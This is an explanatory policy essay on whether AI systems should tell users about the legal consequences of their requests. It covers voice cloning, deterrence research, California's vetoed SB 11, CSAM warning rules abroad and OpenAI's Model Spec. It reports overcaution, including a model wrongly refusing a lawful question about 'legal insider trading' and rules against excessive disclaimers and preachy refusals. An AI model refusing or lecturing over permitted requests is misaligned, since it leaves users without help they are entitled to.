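# Should AI Models Tell Users About the Legal Consequences of Their Requests?

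## What can an AI system tell a user about the law?

AI assistants, image and voice generators and coding tools receive many requests for help with things that are unlawful, or lawful in one jurisdiction (a territory with its own law, such as a country or a US state) and unlawful in another. A legal notice is any statement to the user about whether an act is lawful or what consequences it may have. Some notices are a line of small print next to the text box, and others are sentences that a language model writes within a reply. The provider, the company that runs the system, is responsible for both. Giving a notice is separate from refusing, since a system can carry out a request and add a notice, or refuse without mentioning the law.

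Suppose a woman in Tennessee uploads her uncle's voicemail greeting to a tool that can clone a voice from a short sample. She asks for a thirty-second clip of him apologising for forty years of bad driving, to play at his birthday party.

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* counts a simulation of a person's voice as that person's "voice". Anyone who makes a person's voice available to the public, knowing that the person did not authorise it, can be sued, even if nothing is sold. But the Act exempts satire and parody as far as the First Amendment protects them, and playing a simulated voice to a living room full of relatives may not count as making it available to "the public".

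In Denmark, the law the niece would face is still changing. In January the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described a draft law that would require consent before anyone makes such an imitation available, with parody and satire in principle excluded, and expected it to enter into force in July. According to Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*, a commentary on the draft, the ban covers only public disclosure, so a private party falls outside it. The measure was still a bill in October, according to the headline of Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). A provider that had prepared a Danish notice on January's timetable would have been warning users in late summer about a law that had not yet passed.

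### Four forms of notice

A static notice is a fixed text that every user sees, whatever they ask for. Under *California SB 11 (Artificial intelligence technology)* (2024), a bill that never became law, users would have read in such a notice that depicting someone unlawfully and without consent "may result in civil or criminal liability for the user".

Voice-cloning companies already use something close to a legal notice, the tick-box. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* reported in 2024 that PlayHT asked users to agree that they had "all the necessary rights or consents to clone and use this voice". Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reported that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper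 safeguards against misuse* (2025), those four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) asked only for a tick or a similar declaration. A tick-box is a strange legal notice, though, because the user makes a statement to the company and learns only by implication that the person on the recording has rights.

In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) still complained that Speechify relied on little more than such a box. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes a replacement in which the company issues a phrase, someone reads it aloud, and software compares the speaker's voice with the sample. This process checks for consent rather than giving notice. It would also spoil the niece's surprise, because her uncle would have to read the phrase.

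A triggered warning is fixed text too, but it appears only when a detector flags the request. For example, a classifier might detect that an uploaded recording is of someone other than the account holder, and the user might then see the warning "Publishing a clone of another person's voice without permission may be unlawful where you live."

An in-answer note is a sentence about the law that the model includes in its reply. If the niece asked a chat assistant for the clip, it might provide it and add that playing the clip at the party is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but posting it publicly without her uncle's permission could expose her to a civil claim in Tennessee.

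A reasoned refusal gives the law as the reason for not helping: "I can't clone your uncle's voice, because imitating someone without consent is illegal in Tennessee." This example overstates the Tennessee law, whose liability clauses concern advertising and fundraising, public release, and the distribution of tools built to imitate a particular person. A bare refusal is not a legal notice, even when it is based on a rule about legality. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, a 2024 post on the company's rules for its models, gives "I can't help with that" as the ideal reply to someone who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting. The reply follows from a rule to comply with applicable laws, but it tells the user nothing about those laws.

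A static notice comes from the provider, and a lawyer can review its wording, including the choice between "may" and "will", before any user sees it. A lawyer can also review the wording of a triggered warning in advance, but not the detector's decision to display it. The model writes an in-answer note during the conversation, so nobody reviews it before the user reads it, and the wording differs from user to user. The wording of a reasoned refusal may come from either the provider or the model.

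Checked text is less informative when it has to be true for every user in every jurisdiction. The Californian sentence, that unlawful use may have legal consequences, is close to a tautology. It can hardly be wrong, but it doesn't help the niece work out whether her own use is unlawful. The model's note covers Tennessee, the party, and the difference between playing a clip and posting it, which is what she would want to know, but any of it might be mistaken.

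A user can also get a disclaimer from the model and a reminder from the product at the same time. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) asks models to include a concise disclaimer when they deal with sensitive legal, medical or financial questions. ChatGPT also displays a general reminder to check important facts, whatever the model writes.

### What a notice can contain

A legal notice can contain four kinds of claims: that the act is or may be unlawful, what the penalty is, how likely the act is to be detected, and what the provider will do, such as block the request, suspend the account or report the user.

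Providers are better placed to describe some consequences than others. ConductAtlas' *ElevenLabs Usage Policy*, a third-party commentary on that company's terms, warns that someone who uploads another person's recordings without documented consent risks losing their account, on top of any civil or criminal liability. ElevenLabs can speak with authority about the account because it decides who keeps one, but it depends on its lawyers for claims about liability. It is hard to see where a provider would get a figure for the likelihood of detection, and if the true figure is tiny, publishing it would encourage misuse.

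That gap matters because of how deterrence is supposed to work. Deterrence means refraining from an act because of its expected legal consequences. Nagin's *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological evidence, traces the theory to the Enlightenment writers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham and gives its three components. Certainty is the probability that someone who commits the crime will receive a legal sanction, severity is how onerous the sanction is, and immediacy (or celerity) is how soon it follows. Certainty is the product of several probabilities, including the probability that the authorities catch the offender and the probability that a court convicts a caught offender.

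A notice that states only the penalty leaves out the chances of being sued and of losing, which both lower the expected cost. For example, California's Civil Code allows damages of at least $750 against someone who knowingly uses another person's voice in advertising without consent. Suppose, with invented odds, that one in a hundred such advertisers is sued and half of those lose. Leaving aside legal fees and any larger award, the expected cost is 0.01 × 0.5 × $750, or $3.75.

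Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. This is partly because arrest itself has consequences, such as the disapproval of family and friends, even when the sentence is light. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) lists the same point first, but it draws on Nagin's work and so adds official endorsement more than new evidence. The finding is a problem for legal notices, which can easily state the penalty but hardly ever the chance of being caught.

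Raising people's estimates of the risk of punishment may not be enough to deter them. In a study included in Nagin's review, Randi Hjalmarsson looked at young American men reaching the age at which they would be tried in adult rather than juvenile court. Their estimates of the chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points on average, but she found no convincing evidence that they offended less. Reaching that age is different from receiving a warning, but a warning that deters also has to change someone's estimate of what will happen.

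Researchers have paid much less attention to immediacy, partly because it is hard to measure. A provider has an advantage over the courts here because it can suspend an account within seconds.

### Who reads it

Four people could upload the same voicemail greeting and type the same words.

Let us assume that the niece shares the clip only at the party, so her use is lawful. A notice would at best reassure her, and would otherwise annoy or scare her.

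Her cousin wants to post the clip on a public video channel and does not know that any law applies. If an AI system tells him only that this may be unlawful, he may drop the plan without thinking about penalties. He would then be complying because he had learned the rule, not because penalties deterred him.

A former business partner of the uncle already knows that publishing a fake confession in the uncle's voice is unlawful, so telling him this adds nothing. He has not decided whether to do it. If anything dissuades him, it will be the penalty, the chance of getting caught or the prospect of losing his account, so he is the only reader whom the system can deter in the strict sense.

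The last is a fraudster who has already decided to phone the uncle's mother and ask for money. A notice is unlikely to stop him, and one that explains how the provider detects misuse may help him avoid detection. Blocking his request might still work, with or without a notice.

Criminologists sort people in a similar way. In *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, Pogarsky (2002) asked 412 undergraduates to imagine deciding whether to drive home after drinking. He classed 21 per cent as acute conformists, who would obey the law whatever the sanction, and 62 per cent as deterrable, meaning that the threat of a sanction could influence them. He called the rest incorrigible. It would be a mistake to apply those shares to AI users, because the students were answering a questionnaire and practically everyone knows that drunk driving is illegal, so the survey did not cover people like the cousin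 who has never heard of the law.

Deterrability may not be a fixed trait. *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types* (Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr, 2018) applied Pogarsky's scheme to 428 convicted offenders and classified each of them separately for drunk driving, aggravated assault and commercial robbery, so the same person could be classified as deterrable for one offence but not for another.

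### False alarms and misses

The system can see only what the user writes and uploads, so it will often misjudge the user. It may give a legal notice when the act is lawful (a false alarm) or give none when the act is unlawful (a miss).

In a made-up example, 20 of 1,000 requests are unlawful. A static notice, shown with every request, produces 980 false alarms and no misses. A detector that catches 15 of the 20 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the lawful requests produces 49 false alarms and 5 misses. This is much better for lawful users, but 49 of the 64 warnings, about three-quarters, still go to people doing nothing unlawful. Similar results will occur wherever unlawful requests are rare, unless the detector flags very few lawful ones.

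A count of misses also doesn't show which users were missed. Failing to warn the fraudster matters little, since he would probably have gone ahead anyway, but it is much worse to miss the cousin, when one sentence might have been enough.

### Information and advice

A notice can also be too specific to the user's own situation. Greacen, in *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* (2022), revisits a distinction he first proposed for American court staff in 1995. Legal information is facts about the law and the legal process, while legal advice is a recommendation about what a particular client should do in his or her own interest. As a rule of thumb, staff can answer questions that begin with "who", "what", "when", "where" or "how", but not those that contain "should" or "whether". They can hand over a statute but cannot interpret it for the facts of someone's case. AZ Court Help's *FAQ*, a guide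 for court users in Arizona, likewise counts as advice any statement that applies the law to an individual's circumstances. According to the State of Indiana's *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice*, the law does not limit who may give legal information.

An AI system gives information when it tells a user that Tennessee allows a civil action against someone who knowingly publishes another person's voice without authorisation, and advice when it says "Your party is private, so go ahead." A legal note in an answer is useful largely because it fits the user's facts, but the more closely it fits them, the nearer it comes to advice. OpenAI asks its models to equip users with information and leave definitive advice to licensed professionals, which draws roughly the same line.

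The distinction between legal information and legal advice applies to AI providers better than the reasons for it do. Greacen drew it to keep court staff impartial between the two sides of a case. He argued that misinformation was not the danger there, since clerks know court procedure well enough that lawyers ask them about it. An AI provider usually isn't dealing with both sides of a case, and misinformation is a large part of its problem. It is also disputed whether a provider whose model gives legal advice is practising law without a licence.

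### Five requests

The birthday clone is a mild case. The joke is probably harmless, and its legality depends on consent, audience and place. Other requests are harder, and the reason differs for each.

A tenant wants proof that her landlord promised repairs, so she asks an assistant how to record a phone call with him without his noticing. She may not realize that this is a legal question, and she and the landlord may be in different jurisdictions during the call.

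A landlord asks an AI system to write a letter telling a departing tenant that he is keeping the whole deposit. Anything the system says about the law goes to the landlord, but the tenant, who is not in the conversation, has the most use for it.

If a teenager asks an image generator for a fake nude of a classmate, the generator would presumably refuse, whatever the provider's policy on legal notices. The open question is whether the refusal should mention the law and, if so, how to word it for a user who may be fourteen.

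If a woman in a place that restricts abortion pills asks an AI system about them, the law may be part of the danger she faces. A notice about the law could change what she does about her health if it is wrong, or if it is accurate but frightening.

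## Which laws already require such warnings?

Few laws require an AI system to tell its users anything about the law. Australia requires some generative AI services to do so when a user looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Britain's regulator expects the same of the largest search services, which can include chatbots, but only for CSAM. In 2025, California nearly adopted a much broader rule for consumer tools that can realistically imitate a person's face or voice, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he was not convinced that a warning would stop wrongdoers.

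### California's SB 11

Senator Angelique Ashby introduced SB 11, a bill mostly about liability, in December 2024. California already lets people sue anyone who uses their name, voice or likeness in advertising or merchandise without consent, and already punishes some kinds of false impersonation. SB 11 would have clarified that both sets of rules cover "digital replicas", meaning highly realistic computer-generated imitations of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence technology* (2025), the warning was meant to notify consumers of these laws.

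Legislators changed the warning several times. An early draft, summarised by Legiplex, left the wording to the state's Department of Consumer Affairs and covered only technology "designed to create" a digital replica. By July 2025 the legislators had written the warning themselves. It stated that "unlawful use" of the technology to depict someone without consent could make the user liable under civil or criminal law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence technology* (2025) explains that, under that version, users would have seen the warning before they first used a tool, and then a link to it on every page where they could type a prompt. The maximum penalty was $25,000.

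The final text published by the State of California no longer required providers to show the warning before first use. It kept the link on every prompt page and required a copy in the terms and conditions. A provider would have faced a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each day it offered the tool without the warning. Video games were exempt if the replica stayed inside the game.

The loss of the first-use display probably mattered more than the smaller fine, because only people who click on the link see the warning. The cousin who wants to post the uncle's cloned voice online, and doesn't know that any law applies, has little reason to click.

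The penalties were also oddly proportioned. A provider that omitted the link for one day could have owed more than thirteen times the $750 minimum that California sets for using someone's voice in an advertisement without consent.

A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wanted the bill to require the warning only on products designed and marketed for creating digital replicas. Otherwise, it argued, the rule would cover general-purpose AI tools that can produce a replica but are not advertised as doing so. It also wanted an exemption for businesses and employees who already had the depicted person's consent, and a cap of $5,000 a day. In July Ashby agreed to replace technology "capable of creating" a replica with technology that "enables a user to create" one. This change would probably have excluded few products, if any. A general assistant with a realistic image generator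 would still have needed the link.

### The legislature's reasons

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the warning was meant to raise awareness of the legal consequences of misuse. Ashby went further and said the warnings would identify and discourage misuse.

The committee's analysis gives plenty of evidence that digital replicas do harm. It describes fake nude images of 16 eighth-grade students that circulated at a California middle school in February 2024, and a Hong Kong office that lost $25.6 million after criminals staged a video call with an imitation of its chief financial officer. It also cites a court complaint in which San Francisco's city attorney said people had visited some of the most popular "nudification" websites more than 200 million times in six months. These examples don't show whether a warning behind a link would have changed what anyone did,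 and the analysis cites no study of warnings.

One of its figures might be evidence against a bare legal warning. In a 2023 survey of American men, 74 per cent of those who used deepfake pornography said they felt no guilt about it. People who see nothing wrong in what they are doing may not think the words "unlawful use" apply to them. This is my own interpretation, though, and the survey was about viewers, while the warning was meant for people who make the images.

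The committee looked closely at whether the state could constitutionally force companies to display the sentence. The bill's opponents pointed out that the First Amendment restricts compelled speech as well as censorship. But American courts are lenient about warnings on commercial products. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the required text must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and displaying it must not be unduly burdensome. The Assembly's Judiciary Committee had concluded that an earlier, very similar version of SB 11 met this test.

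This helps explain why the sentence was so uninformative. A more useful sentence, such as "You need this person's permission before you post the clip", would be false for some parodies and news reports, and a company could challenge it more easily. A legislature that writes one text for every user therefore has both a constitutional and a practical reason to keep it vague.

The legal background was easy to misstate. Ashby said that victims could not sue under existing law when someone used their likeness in AI-generated material without consent, but the same analysis describes a 2019 California law that lets people sue over deepfake pornography depicting them.

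### The veto

The Senate passed the bill by 38 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 79 to 0, and the Senate then accepted the Assembly's changes by 37 to 0. The supporters listed by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Industry Association of America and the California District Attorneys Association.

Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. In his message, which the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025) prints in full, he praised the bill's aims and objected to the warning, but not to the provisions on impersonation. His main reason was that it was "unclear whether a warning would be sufficient to dissuade wrongdoers" from impersonating people without their consent. He also noted that omitting the warning would expose providers to significant civil liability.

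In the same message, Newsom mentioned two bills he had signed that year. One requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the user is talking to an artificial system, and the other requires internet companies to warn minors about the dangers of social media. He wrote that such labels can inform the public and reduce harm in some circumstances. He did not explain how SB 11 differed, but its warning was mainly about harm the reader might do to somebody else, while the two he accepted are for people who might be harmed themselves and so have a reason to pay attention.

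His objection is strong if the readers are wrongdoers like the fraudster and the business partner, who already know their plans are illegal.

But Newsom's argument leaves out people who would comply if they knew the rule. The floor analysis had given notice of the law as the purpose of the warning, and a notice can achieve that without dissuading a single determined impersonator. The word "sufficient" also sets a high standard. Hardly anyone would expect a warning to stop impersonation by itself. The practical question is whether it would prevent enough misuse to justify its cost, and neither Newsom nor the legislature offered an estimate. (Researchers have since the early days of this debate had trials of warning messages to draw on, mostly from other fields.)

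Newsom vetoed SB 7 on the same day. It would have required employers to notify workers before using automated systems for employment decisions. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The same objection might apply to SB 11, which would have shown a link about criminal liability to everyone who opened an image generator, including people with harmless requests.

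The legislature could have overridden the veto. The Senate needed 27 votes, ten fewer than the bill had received in September. LegiScan's *CA SB11* shows no vote on an override. On 2 March 2026 the Senate recorded the veto as sustained and struck the bill from its file. If the bill had become law, providers would have had to display the warning from 1 December 2026.

### What came after SB 11

Ashby brought back the liability provisions in 2026 as SB 1111. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Digital replicas* (2026) notes that the new bill resembles SB 11 but lacks the consumer warning that led to the veto. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), most Californian laws signed in one year take effect on 1 January of the next, and the text of SB 1111 sets no other date.

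California has made clear that users can be liable for digital replicas, but it has not required anyone to warn them. Legislatures rarely arrange for people to be told about a new offence at the moment they might commit it. Ashby's original plan combined liability with a warning, but only the liability part survived, which helps victims after the event.

Another Californian bill of 2026, SB 1142, would instead have required the terms of service of every generative AI tool to prohibit unlawful replicas, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *Digital Dignity Act* (2026). A general ban on unauthorised replicas would have met this requirement, according to the bill's text on CalMatters. Users who read the terms would have learned what the provider forbids, which may be more or less than the law forbids. A committee held the bill back in May.

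New York's legislature passed a bill in March 2026 that, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), would require generative AI systems to warn users conspicuously that outputs may be inaccurate. Such a notice might make users more careful about an assistant's statements on the law, but it would not tell them whether their own plans were lawful.

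### Warnings about CSAM in Australia and Britain

The Australian and British rules use triggered warnings, so most users never see them.

Australia's 2024 industry standard for designated internet services, a broad category that includes many websites and apps, requires providers of "high impact" generative AI services to show a message to users who seek CSAM (section 22(3)(e)). The message must cover the risks of such material and the fact that it is criminal.

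The "high impact" category covers services, whatever their size or popularity, that could generate seriously harmful material and lack sufficient controls to prevent it. A provider can leave the category by improving its controls, which is a sensible incentive, but this means the duty to warn falls on the providers that have taken the fewest precautions. An image generator with good safeguards would refuse a request for such material, and this provision would not oblige its provider to mention the law.

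A teenager who asks for a fake nude of a classmate may not think of the picture as child abuse material. Whether he is "seeking CSAM" depends on the classmate's age, which he may not mention. He needs the information more than most people who search for such material deliberately, but a detector that looks for explicit terms could easily miss him.

In Britain, the relevant measure is ICS F2 in the code on illegal content that Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote for search services. It applies to large general search services. A provider that follows the code counts as having met the corresponding duty under the Online Safety Act 2023, but it may meet that duty in another way.

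Under ICS F2, a search triggers a warning when its wording clearly suggests that the user may be looking for CSAM. The warning should tell the user that the material is illegal and point to help for people who want to avoid offending. Its tone has to suit children too, because the user may be a child. The measure also calls for input from people with relevant expertise, so a provider's lawyers should not draft the text alone.

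Ofcom's measure also tells providers not to show the warning for terms that on their face have nothing to do with CSAM. Many of the code words offenders use are ordinary words with an innocent meaning. Warning everyone who typed one would accuse many innocent people, teach them the code, and let offenders know that the provider had noticed it. Under this rule, some offenders get no warning. Ofcom accepts these misses to reduce false alarms, whereas SB 11 would have had no misses but an enormous number of false alarms.

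Some AI chatbots count as search services. Ofcom said in a November 2024 open letter that a generative AI tool is a search service if it lets users search more than one website or database, for example by providing live web results. Voice-cloning tools and chatbots that answer only from what they learned in training do not qualify. ICS F2 applies to a qualifying chatbot only if it is also large enough.

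### Photocopiers and drones

The US Copyright Act of 1976 lets libraries make certain copies for their readers, on conditions that include displaying a copyright warning where they take orders and printing it on the order forms. The federal regulation 37 CFR 201.14 sets the wording of the warning, which states that copyright law governs photocopies, that a library may supply one only under certain conditions, and that a reader who goes beyond "fair use" may be liable for infringement. The warning also reserves the library's right to refuse an order that it thinks would break the law.

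The notice on self-service copying machines comes from section 108(f)(1) of the Act itself, not from this regulation, though people often associate the two. Under that section, a library is not liable for what people copy on an unsupervised machine if the machine displays a notice that copying may be subject to copyright law. An AI provider is in a similar position, because it supplies a powerful copying tool and can't supervise each user.

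The copyright notice protects the library from liability. Under SB 11, providers would have paid a penalty for omitting the warning but gained no immunity by showing it. The copyright notice therefore protects the library even if every reader ignores it, while SB 11's warning had no comparable function beyond informing users. Whether a notice should protect an AI provider in this way is part of the wider question of who is responsible for what users do and what they are told.

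Under the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2019/945, manufacturers of drones in the classes meant for ordinary low-risk flying must include a notice, published by the EU's aviation safety agency, that sets out the limits and duties that apply to the person flying the drone. Unlike the Californian sentence, the notice gives buyers rules they can follow. This is possible because the main rules are the same across the Union and depend mostly on facts such as the drone's weight and where it flies. A standard notice couldn't tell users whether a cloned voice is lawful, because that depends on consent and purpose, which vary from case to case.

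### How the rules compare

| Rule | When the user sees the notice | Who writes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 11 (vetoed) | On following a link beside the prompt box, or reading the terms | The legislature | Possible civil or criminal liability |
| Australia, section 22(3)(e) | When seeking CSAM on a "high impact" AI service | The provider | Risk and criminality |
| Britain, ICS F2 | When a search clearly suggests an interest in CSAM | The provider, with expert input | Illegality and sources of help |
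| US library copying orders | At the order desk and on the order form | The federal government | Conditions for copying and possible liability |
| EU drones | On opening the box | The EU's aviation safety agency | Limits and duties when flying |

In every case, a private company or a library delivers the notice. None of these rules requires a model to write a statement of law for a particular user. Where the notice goes to everyone, a public body has written or published the text, so the organisation displaying it does not have to work out the law itself. The Australian and British rules leave the wording to the provider, but there is little doubt that the material they cover is illegal.

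The evidence behind the rules is uneven. California's legislature had evidence of a serious problem but none that its remedy would help. The rules on CSAM have stronger support, because researchers have studied online legal warnings more in that field than in any other. Their results don't necessarily apply to voice cloning. There is no lawful way to seek out CSAM, so a warning can state flatly that the material is illegal and suggest where to get help. Most people who clone a voice may be doing something lawful, so a warning for them has to explain which uses are illegal.

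## What do developers instruct their models to do, and what do the models do?

The law rarely requires an AI system to mention the law, so developers mostly decide when their models should. OpenAI first published its rules for its models, the Model Spec, in 2024. The rules allow a model to tell users that an act is illegal but seldom require it to, and they contain more warnings against lecturing than against silence. Researchers who test models from different developers find that some name the offence in about half of their replies, while others almost never do.

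### How OpenAI's rules have changed

In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told its models not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity" under the heading "Comply with applicable laws". In the version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), the rule on complying with laws covered the limits that the law places on the AI system, and a separate rule covered users who want help with something illicit. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17.

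The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganised its guidance around five values, including minimising harm and being faithful to what people intend. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one and judged them similar in both philosophy and practice. The October 2025 rules are therefore still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though not to its current wording.

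### Which rules can be switched off

OpenAI gives every rule a level of authority. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, from defaults, which are the model's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. Neither users nor businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can override a hard rule. Overriding some defaults takes an explicit instruction, while a hint is enough for others.

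| Rule in October 2025 | Who could switch it off | What it meant for legal notices |
|---|---|---|
| Do not facilitate illicit behaviour | Nobody | Refuse; the model may mention illegality and possible consequences |
| Comply with applicable laws | Only OpenAI | Tell the user when the law makes OpenAI leave something out |
| Give information, not regulated advice | A business using the model | Add a concise disclaimer |
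| Do not lie | A business or a user, explicitly | Do not deliberately withhold facts that would change the user's understanding |
| Highlight possible misalignments | A business or a user, even by implication | Briefly mention a conflict with the user's long-term goals |
| Be helpful when refusing | A business or a user, even by implication | Never preach |

OpenAI's firmest rule about mentioning the law applies when a country's law obliges it to remove something from an answer. The model must then tell the user, in every affected reply, what kind of information is missing and why. No comparable duty covers users whose own plans may be illegal, such as the tenant who wants to record her landlord without his noticing. The model may tell her that this could be unlawful, and an honesty rule gives it some reason to, but no OpenAI rule requires it.

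### Users who reveal an illegal plan

OpenAI instructed its model to refuse when a user asks for help with something illicit. The model may then give "neutral, factual information about the illicit nature and possible consequences" of the act, if appropriate, without judging or shaming the user. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should normally assume the best and help. It must not ask what the user intends in order to decide whether to refuse.

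Suppose the uncle's former business partner asks for a fake confession and says he wants to use it to ruin the uncle. The model refuses, perhaps with a sentence about the law. The cousin who asks for a funny clip to post online reveals nothing illicit, so this rule gives the model no reason to mention the law to him. Under this rule, the model therefore gives legal information mainly to people who have stated a bad purpose, many of whom already know the law.

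OpenAI illustrated its rules with short exchanges and marked replies as compliant or not. Few of the compliant replies tell users that their own plan is illegal. In the clearest one, a user is thinking of joining the Islamic State. The reply mentions that supporting terrorist organisations is "illegal in many jurisdictions and can have serious legal consequences", and suggests talking to someone the user trusts. Another user demands instructions for mailing anthrax, in iambic pentameter, and gets a refusal in verse that calls the act "a heinous crime".

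Other approved replies omit the law even where it is the obvious objection. One user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model declines and offers help with appealing the insurer's decision, but doesn't mention forgery or fraud. A patient whose doctor has already approved the treatment might think the signature is a formality, and one sentence about the law would correct that. Perhaps OpenAI assumed that everyone knows this is illegal.

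The teenager's request for a fake nude of a classmate falls under an absolute ban on sexual content involving minors. OpenAI approved two replies to a request for a written sexual story involving a minor. One only refuses, and the other offers a non-sexual story about the consequences, including the legal ones. Neither reply tells the user that such material may be a crime, which a fourteen-year-old could well need to hear.

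OpenAI also gave an example of a model wrongly refusing a request on legal grounds. A user types "legal insider trading", and the model refuses, saying that insider trading is illegal and unethical. OpenAI marked this as a violation because company insiders can lawfully trade their own company's shares if they follow the regulator's rules.

### Users who have not noticed a legal problem

The tenant's case is harder, because she hasn't asked about the law and may not suspect it matters. Under OpenAI's rule on "possible misalignments", the model should usually just do the task. But if the conversation seems to be heading against the user's long-term goals, the model should say so briefly and then respect the user's decision. In OpenAI's example, a user wants to resign tomorrow after telling the model in earlier conversations that saving for a home is a priority. The model points out the conflict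 before drafting the resignation letter.

Avoiding court is presumably a long-term goal for most people, so the same reasoning would support a note to the tenant, and would support telling the landlord who wants to keep the whole deposit that his letter may get him sued. But OpenAI did not list legal trouble among its examples of such conflicts, and it placed the rule at the lowest level of authority, so a user who sounds impatient with caveats might already have overridden it.

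The rule against lying gives stronger support for telling users about legal consequences. OpenAI said a model lies by omission if it deliberately withholds information that would materially change the user's understanding. It also asked models to be open about the possible side effects of their advice, especially those the request did not clearly imply. Possible prosecution is surely a side effect of advice on secret recording. On this reading, a model that explains how to record someone secretly but knowingly leaves out the recording law has not been fully honest.

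OpenAI's examples don't show how far this goes. In its best-developed example of a user at risk, the user asks whether it is bad to take fentanyl twice a week. The approved reply covers overdose, addiction and treatment, but not the law. This may well be the right choice, since the drug could kill the user and a mention of prosecution might discourage a frightened person from asking for help.

In another pair of examples, users want to advertise for a flatmate in Brooklyn. The model leaves out one user's exclusion of white people and calls it discriminatory, but writes the advertisement without comment for another user who wants to exclude parents. American fair-housing law also protects families with children, although it may not apply to people choosing someone to share their own home. OpenAI may therefore have approved in advance a reply that fails to warn the user about a legal problem.

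OpenAI gives its model firmer instructions about physical danger. If a user's video shows unstable scaffolding overhead, the model should interrupt, under a rule that nobody can switch off. But it should wait until the danger is reasonably clear. When someone walks away from a lit stove, the model should say nothing until black smoke rises from the pan. OpenAI leaves the threshold for mentioning legal risks to the model, which could apply a similar one by noting a likely criminal offence but not a remote chance of a civil claim.

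A model that is unsure of the law has a reason not to mention it. OpenAI ranked a wrong answer as worse than no answer, even when the wrong answer is hedged, and told models to omit details they are unsure of unless the reply needs them. A tenant who asks how to record a call doesn't strictly need to be told about consent, so a model that is unsure of her state's law could justify leaving it out, even though she would be better off knowing there is a legal question to look up.

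The ban applies to questions about the user's intent, and OpenAI allowed other questions when the answer would change the reply. For example, a user who asks about colleges in Rochester should get an answer for the city in New York and an invitation to say if he meant another Rochester. The model could still tell the tenant what it believes the rule is in one state and ask whether she and the landlord are both there.

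### Disclaimers and lectures

OpenAI wanted answers to legal questions to carry a disclaimer, which could be a statement that the model is not a professional, a recommendation to see one, or both. This differs from a legal notice, though the two are easy to confuse. The tenant would learn nothing about the law on recording calls from "I'm not a lawyer." She could get a compliant disclaimer and still break the law by following the rest of the answer.

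OpenAI was aware that a model can give a disclaimer instead of an answer. In one worked example, a user asks whether to buy a company's shares. One reply says the model is not a licensed adviser and then offers only generalities, and OpenAI marks it as a violation. The approved reply also has a disclaimer, but it tells the user that index funds serve most people better than individual shares and offers to set out the case for and against buying. None of the worked examples under this rule concerns a legal question.

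Several other rules discourage caveats. OpenAI told models to avoid excessive disclaimers, partly because users may find them condescending, and never to be preachy when refusing. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI approves a reply that mentions heavy regulation, because a founder has to plan for it, but treats a reply that opens with ethical questions as a violation. A legal notice probably irritates users least when it gives them useful business information, as this one does.

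Some tasks call for no legal note. When a user asks how to say "is weed legal here? where can i get it?" in German, the approved reply is only the translation. If another program will read the output, a model should not add unrequested remarks, because a sentence about copyright could break the software. A business that uses an OpenAI model in its own voice-cloning app would have to write and display the legal notice itself.

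OpenAI also barred its models from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality". This ban includes whistleblowing, although the company itself may refer some cases to the police after human review. Under this rule, a model can still mention a legal penalty to help the user or to carry out OpenAI's other instructions, but not because it has made obedience to the law a goal of its own.

### What the October 2026 version changes

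Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired much of its detailed guidance on style. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that style should now depend more on what users prefer. In 2025 the rules against preachy refusals and unnecessary disclaimers were in the chapter on style, so they are among the rules most likely to have been shortened or dropped. Models would not necessarily lecture more as a result, because few users prefer to be lectured.

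The new values include helping people to understand, choose and act for themselves. This could favour legal notices, because a person who doesn't know that an act is illegal isn't freely choosing whether to risk it. OpenAI also wants models to follow relevant social and professional norms, but a model has to judge whose norms apply. A solicitor who noticed that a client was about to record someone unlawfully would mention it, but a shop assistant selling the recorder probably wouldn't.

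Better examples would help with such cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations already point to the same answer, so the examples don't show the model or the reader what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

### How closely OpenAI's models follow the rules

OpenAI describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of how its models behave. The company says this gap exists because training may lag behind a new rule, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. It adds that a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in a new setting.

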